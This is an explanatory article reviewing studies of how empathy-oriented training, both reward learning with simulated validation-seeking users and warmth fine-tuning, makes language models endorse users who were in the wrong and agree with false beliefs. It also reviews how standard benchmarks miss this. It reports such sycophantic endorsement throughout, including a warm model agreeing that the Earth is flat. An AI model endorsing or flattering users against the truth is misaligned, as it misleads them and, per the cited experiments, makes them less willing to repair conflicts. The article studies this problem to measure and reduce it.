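Two language models, Qwen3.6 and Gemma-4, judged whether each reply endorsed the poster, meaning that it cleared them of blame and named no fault of theirs. To check these judgments, two people labelled 150 of the replies. They agreed with each other on 132, and the models matched their labels on those at least 96% of the time.

The original model endorsed 34% of at-fault posters, according to Qwen3.6. After training without validation-seeking users, it endorsed between 34% and 36%. The figure rose as the share of these users increased, and the table gives the increases in percentage points.

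| Change in endorsement of at-fault posters | Qwen3.6 | Gemma-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Per 10 points of share, no request | +3.1 | +4.4 |
| Per 10 points of share, honesty requested | +3.4 | +4.1 |
| Average of the 24.6% and 50% runs, no request | +12.7 | +16.0 |
| Average of the 24.6% and 50% runs, honesty requested | +11.1 | +15.0 |

The trend holds on average but not for every pair of runs. When posters asked for honesty, one run at 24.6% raised endorsement by 13.4 points, while one at 50% raised it by only 10.6. Endorsement also rose under a third, more lenient judge, but only by about 1 point per 10 points of share. Zhang and colleagues repeated the 50% condition with a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, and endorsement rose by around 20 points. It also rose by 6 points in one Llama run without validation-seeking users, so the user mix doesn't explain all of the change in that model.

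Asking for honesty gave no measurable protection. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the request blocked 13% of the rise, but the margin of error runs from −18% to 34%, so the true figure could be zero. Even before training, the request lowered endorsement by less than 4 points. If the user who screamed at her sister had asked for the plain truth, these models would have been about as likely to tell her that she was not in the wrong.

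### A lower bar or poorer judgment?

A model could endorse more at-fault posters because it has become worse at telling who was at fault, or because it judges fault as well as before but has become more willing to endorse posters in general. Zhang and colleagues separated these explanations with signal-detection theory, which psychologists use to analyse yes-or-no decisions.

The theory assumes each post has a score for how blameless the poster seems. The scores of posters the forum cleared form one bell curve, and the scores of those it blamed form an overlapping curve centred on a lower score. The model endorses every poster whose score is above a cut-off. Discrimination (d′) is the distance between the centres of the two curves. The criterion (c) is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between those centres, so a lower c means the model endorses posters more readily.

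Both can be calculated from two endorsement rates, H for posters the forum cleared and F for those it blamed:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F)).

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. It gives 0 for a half, positive numbers for larger proportions and negative ones for smaller. The original model endorsed 61% of the posters the forum had cleared and 34% of those it had blamed. Since z(0.61) is 0.28 and z(0.34) is −0.41,

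d′ = 0.28 − (−0.41) = 0.69

c = −½ × (0.28 − 0.41) = 0.07.

A d′ of 0.69 is low. The model distinguished the two groups better than chance, but it endorsed a third of the people the forum had blamed and failed to endorse well over a third of those the forum had cleared.

According to Qwen3.6's labels, raising the share of validation-seeking users by 50 points lowered c, the threshold for endorsing a user, by 0.46 and raised d′, which measures how well the model distinguishes users in the right from users in the wrong, by 0.12. Applying these changes to the original model gives a c of −0.39 and a d′ of 0.81, or endorsement rates of 79% for users in the right and 50% for users in the wrong. If training had damaged discrimination instead, the rates might have been 61% and 50%, for example, which would give a d′ of only 0.28.

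Training made the model more likely to endorse posters, whether the forum had blamed or cleared them. For 500 posters in each group, the calculation gives about 80 more endorsements of those blamed and about 90 more of those cleared. If both kinds of mistake count equally, the trained model does no worse than the original, because the added endorsements go to slightly more people who deserve them than people who don't. Whether this trade is acceptable depends on how much harm each mistake does. Someone wrongly denied reassurance may feel hurt, while someone wrongly reassured may never apologise to the person they wronged.

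The calculation assumes that the two bell curves are equally wide, which a single pair of rates can't confirm. It also doesn't distinguish replies that criticise the poster from replies that take no position. Gemma-4's labels gave a larger fall in c (0.69) and a smaller rise in d′ (0.06, which could be chance), so the conclusion is the same with either judge's labels.

### Why the effect reaches other users

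To give validation only to the users who want it, the policy has to identify them. Zhang and colleagues found that a user's opening message was a poor guide to the user's hidden intention. Predictions based on it were right 63% of the time after adjusting for group size, compared with 50% for guessing.

Suppose, as an invented example, that endorsing a user raises the reward by 0.3 if the user wants validation and makes no difference otherwise. Endorsement then raises the average reward by 0.3 times the share of users who want validation, which is 0 at 0%, 0.07 at 24.6% and 0.15 at 50%. A policy that treats all users alike will learn to endorse more as that share grows, even when users want something else. During training, endorsement of users who wanted help with reflection or analysis rose from 71% to 92%. Users who wanted to be challenged did little to counteract this, because the policy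 rarely challenged anyone.

Zhang and colleagues then told the policy what each user wanted, either in its instructions or in the user's first message. The trained models endorsed at least 96% of posters who said they wanted validation, whether or not they were at fault. When posters stated other goals, the models endorsed those at fault less often than the original model did, by 5 to 33 points depending on the run and the judge. For posters who simply asked for honesty, endorsement remained about 3 points above the original model's level.

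Stating the user's goal therefore keeps the model from wrongly siding with most users who want candour, but it makes things worse for at-fault users who want comfort, because the model sides with nearly all of them. The model also doesn't distinguish users who are at fault from those who aren't any better than before. Stating the goal would have limited use in any case, since few real users say they want validation.

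### Is the user mix or the empathy score to blame?

A defender of empathy rewards could reply, with good evidence, that Zhang and colleagues found a fault in the choice of users, not in the score. The reward formula was the same in every run, and models trained without validation-seekers endorsed users about as much as they had before training. The amount of training doesn't explain the difference. Models trained with more validation-seekers drifted further from the original model, but among models that had drifted equally far, those trained with more validation-seekers endorsed users more.

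Zhang and colleagues still found the effect after replacing the mood score with a language model's rating of the whole conversation. The rater saw neither the user's hidden intention nor the mood score, and its instructions didn't mention agreement. When at-fault posters asked for honesty, models trained with 50% validation-seekers endorsed them 13 points more often than models trained with none, compared with a gap of 17 points when the mood score was the reward. The rater could still see how users reacted, and its ratings correlated at .76 with their mood, so it probably picked up their preference for endorsement from those reactions.

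A mood reward, though, is hard to separate from the users, because the score is whatever they report. A designer who chooses the users therefore also chooses what the score will favour. Removing the validation-seekers would fix the problem in the simulator, but a developer who later trained on real customers' reactions couldn't remove them so easily. Nobody knows how many real users want to hear that they did nothing wrong, or how strongly they would reward it.

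EPITOME's classifier never sees how the user reacts, so a user's wish for validation can't affect its score in the way that Zhang and colleagues observed. Replies that endorse the user could still happen to score higher, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test that. Their results therefore don't show that PARTNER's reward makes models take sides, nor do their runs without validation-seekers show that a classifier is safe.

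Changing the reward directly proved unreliable. Zhang and colleagues penalised endorsement of users who wanted reflection or debate. Over three runs, endorsement fell in one and rose in another. In the third, it fell with users like those in training but rose when new posters asked for honesty. A penalty that applied only when the user was at fault removed endorsement in one run, partly removed it in a second and failed in a third. The researchers don't recommend either penalty as a fix.

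### Models that developers have released

Zhang and colleagues also tested seven publicly available models trained for empathy with reinforcement learning, comparing each with the model it was built from. They discarded one because about a fifth of its replies were cut off. According to both judges, five of the other six were more likely than their base models to endorse at-fault posters who had asked for honesty. The five were three versions of RLVER, the smaller MINT model and Kardia-R1.

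The largest reported change was in Kardia-R1, whose endorsement rate rose from 30% to 64%. Its reward didn't include a simulated user's mood, so endorsement may also rise without a mood reward. But the model could have learned to endorse people during the imitation stage of training, before reinforcement learning began. Testing the model after imitation alone would show how much each stage contributed.

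The exception was MINT-4B, the larger of two models that Zhan and colleagues trained to combine empathy with variety. Its endorsement rate changed by −0.4 points according to one judge and +2.6 according to the other. Before the test, Zhang and colleagues had recorded a prediction that both MINT-4B and RLVER's GRPO model would show the effect, but only the RLVER model did. A reward for empathetic replies evidently doesn't always make a model endorse at-fault users more often, although the smaller MINT model, trained in the same way, did so.

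Even the RLVER model's rise was modest, at 3.1 or 5.6 points depending on the judge. Two of the researchers' own runs with the same share of validation-seekers produced rises of 6 and 13 points according to the first judge. DeepSeek-V3 simulated the users when the RLVER model was trained, while Qwen3.6 simulated them in the new runs. This difference may matter, since Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the effect depends on how strongly the simulator rewards validation. The released models also differ from their bases in training data and method as well as reward, so these comparisons are weaker evidence than the controlled experiment.

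The controlled experiment also has limits. It used small models that were about two years old. They were trained on conversations in Chinese, then tested on single replies to English posts. Qwen3.6 both played the users and judged the replies, although Gemma-4 and the human annotators provided independent checks. Nobody has repeated the experiment with real users or with a current frontier model.

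### Why a measure of validation missed the change

Developers who relied on standard benchmarks would probably not have noticed that the trained models sided more often with users who were in the wrong. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, endorsement of at-fault posters rose by 6 to 25 points after training. On ELEPHANT's validation metric, the same replies scored between 8 points lower and 2 points higher than the original model's.

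Cheng and colleagues' metric uses GPT-4o to judge whether a reply is emotionally validating, meaning that it shows an understanding of the other person's emotions and feelings. Their examples include "your feelings are valid" and "That must be challenging", and the prompt says that sharing a relatable experience may also count. These criteria resemble EPITOME's, and neither set covers whether the reply names a fault. Among warm replies from Qwen models that named the poster's fault, Zhang and colleagues found that the metric counted 73% to 92% as validating.

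Suppose that before training, a model sends Reply C to the user who screamed at her sister, acknowledging how she felt and calling the screaming unfair. After training, it sends Reply A, which says she had every right to be angry. The metric would probably count both replies as validating, so the score would stay the same even though the model no longer tells her she did something wrong.

The score also had little room to rise, because a hosted version of Qwen2.5-7B already validated 78% of at-fault posters in Cheng and colleagues' tests. Zhang and colleagues found that the same model endorsed 34% of them. The two studies used different samples and instructions, but the gap suggests that much of what the validation score counts is acknowledgment rather than endorsement.

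The forum's readers validated at-fault posters in only 7% of their top-voted comments, while the average for 11 language models was 50 percentage points higher. Only part of that gap should be read as flattery, because the forum's readers come to give verdicts and often give them rudely. One comment that Cheng and colleagues print as an example of a non-flattering reply begins "YTA. Oh, lord." A counsellor who acknowledged the poster's feelings before naming the fault would count as more validating than the forum, and many people would prefer the counsellor's reply.

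The change didn't show up on other benchmarks either. On a test of whether models adopt users' opinions or abandon correct answers under pressure, the trained Qwen models scored within about 4 points of the original. On EQ-Bench 3, the test of emotional intelligence on which PERM had improved, their scores ranged from 48 to 58, against 50 for the original, and didn't vary consistently with the share of validation-seekers. Zhang and colleagues recommend splitting the test posts by who was at fault and including a request for honesty.

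### How far to trust a forum's verdict

Splitting posts by fault requires someone to decide who was at fault. On Reddit, voters decide after hearing only the poster's side. Cheng and colleagues call these verdicts a useful approximation of the most common human response, but warn that they reflect the views of Reddit's users and, more broadly, Western and American norms. A family that considers lateness a serious insult might judge the sisters' quarrel differently from one that considers it normal.

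Mistakes in the forum's verdicts can't by themselves explain why endorsement rose, because Zhang and colleagues compared each trained model with the original on the same posts. Such mistakes do affect how harmful the rise is, since some posters the forum blamed may have deserved support. But training raised endorsement of both the posters the forum blamed and those it didn't, so reclassifying some posts would still leave a rise in each group.

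Cheng and colleagues devised a test that depends less on the forum's norms. They took 1,591 posts whose writers the forum had judged not in the wrong, had GPT-4o retell each from the other person's point of view, and asked each model for a verdict on both versions. Even a model with unusual moral standards should favour only one side. On average, the models cleared both sides in 48% of the pairs. The rate was 15% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and 62% for Qwen2.5-7B. GPT-4o's retellings may make the other person's conduct sound more reasonable than it was, which would inflate these figures.

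The test used general-purpose models, so it doesn't isolate the effect of empathy rewards, but it shows that Zhang and colleagues started from a model that already tended to agree with whoever was speaking. The same training might have a different effect on a base model that took sides less often.

### Training for warmth

Imitation training, like reinforcement learning, can make a model more agreeable. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 replies from real chatbot conversations in a warmer style, with more expressions of empathy, informal words and validating language, but without changing their content. They then trained five models, ranging from Llama-8b to GPT-4o, to imitate the rewrites.

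The warm models' error rate on questions about medicine, general knowledge, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories was on average 7.4 percentage points higher than the original models'. The gap grew to 11 points when the user stated a false belief along with the question, and to 12.1 points when the user also expressed an emotion. In the paper's example, a user who feels down says that the Earth is flat, and the warm model sympathises and agrees.

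The researchers checked several other explanations for the errors. Three models trained on the same conversations in a cold style made about as many mistakes as the original models, or fewer. The warm models did about as well as before on most tests of knowledge and mathematics, and refused harmful requests as often. Their replies were shorter, but adjusting for length barely changed the result. Something about the warm style itself probably caused the errors, although the warm and cold replies may have differed in other ways.

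This is good evidence that teaching a model to sound caring can make it more likely to agree with mistaken users. It is only indirect evidence about users who have behaved badly, because a quarrel often has no correct answer, unlike a question about the Earth's shape. Ibrahim and colleagues mention early evidence that their warm models were also more likely to affirm users when they shouldn't have in personal advice, but their main tests didn't cover such cases. The experiment didn't use an empathy reward, and because the rewrites included validating language, it can't separate the effect of acknowledging feelings from the effect of affirming the user in general.

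In Zhang and colleagues' runs without validation-seekers, training on users' moods didn't increase endorsement. But none of their models became noticeably more validating by ELEPHANT's metric, so those runs don't test what happens when a model becomes warmer, and they don't conflict with this result. A reward that raised warmth as much as Ibrahim and colleagues' rewrites did might increase endorsement even if no user asked for it.

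"I don't think the takeaway is 'warmth is bad,'" Ibrahim told PsyPost in *Training AI chatbots to be warm and empathetic*. Her paper suggests training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies by skilled therapists, but leaves open whether that would work.

### What endorsement does to the people who receive it

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* reports three experiments, with 2,405 participants in total, that measured how people respond to endorsement. In two of them, participants imagined being a poster whom the Reddit forum had blamed for a conflict, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised the poster's actions. In the third, participants spent eight turns discussing a real conflict of their own with a chatbot that either endorsed or criticised what they had done.

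The table shows the difference between people who received endorsement and people who received criticism, on scales from 1 to 7.

| Experiment | Participants | How right they felt | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral style | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

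The measure of willingness to repair combined three statements, about apologising, doing something to make things better and changing one's own behaviour. Participants also wrote a message to the other person, and 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement.

Participants nevertheless rated the endorsing replies 9% to 15% higher for quality, trusted their source more, and were more inclined to return to it. If the user who screamed at her sister reacted in the same way, she would rate Reply A above Reply C and then be less likely to call and apologise. A reward based on ratings like hers would favour the reply that left the quarrel unresolved. Existing preference data already slightly favour emotional validation, which Cheng and colleagues found in 38% of the preferred replies to personal questions and 33% of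 the rejected ones.

The size of the effect is uncertain because the experiments had no neutral condition. The critical chatbot in the live chat had instructions to treat the user's actions as unreasonable and morally unacceptable, whatever they were, so some of the difference may come from criticism making people more apologetic rather than endorsement making them less so. Nobody had judged who was at fault in the real conflicts, so some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. Apart from the messages, the experiments measured only what people said they would do, and the researchers didn't follow up to see whether anyone apologised.

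### Can a model acknowledge feelings without endorsing?

One result from these experiments supports the distinction between acknowledgment and endorsement. In the first experiment, the verdict in the reply affected how right people felt and how willing they were to repair the conflict, while a warm, friendly style made no significant difference to either. Friendliness isn't the same as acknowledging a feeling, but the result suggests that making replies colder would make them less comforting without reducing the harm.

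*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* makes a similar distinction. Under its 2026 classification rules, a reply that goes along with a user's cue is sycophantic only if it damages the integrity of what the user is told. Telling the user that it makes sense to feel horrible would not be sycophantic, but telling her that the screaming was justified might be.

Training a model against all validation can also remove the acceptable kind. Cheng and colleagues trained Llama-8B to prefer validating replies only where people's own replies had been validating. On posts by people at fault, it then validated about as rarely as the forum's readers did. But on ordinary requests for advice, it validated 12 percentage points less often than people did, although before training it had validated far more often than they did. Models instructed to validate "when it is appropriate" tended to validate nearly everyone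 or hardly anyone.

The distinction is also harder to maintain in practice than to define. *Position* (2026) describes users who feared they were losing touch with reality while their chatbots kept affirming their interpretations of events. Relatives who read the conversations said the users had taken ordinary supportive language as part of the evidence that the chatbot agreed with them. The researchers behind the three experiments had a related problem when they considered adding a neutral condition, because participants often took neutral replies as approval.

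Reply B sympathises with the user and takes nobody's side, but if she hears approval in it, it too could leave her feeling that she has nothing to apologise for. Zhang and colleagues' judges would not count it as endorsement, since it never says that she was in the right, so a model that gives such replies could still score well on their test.
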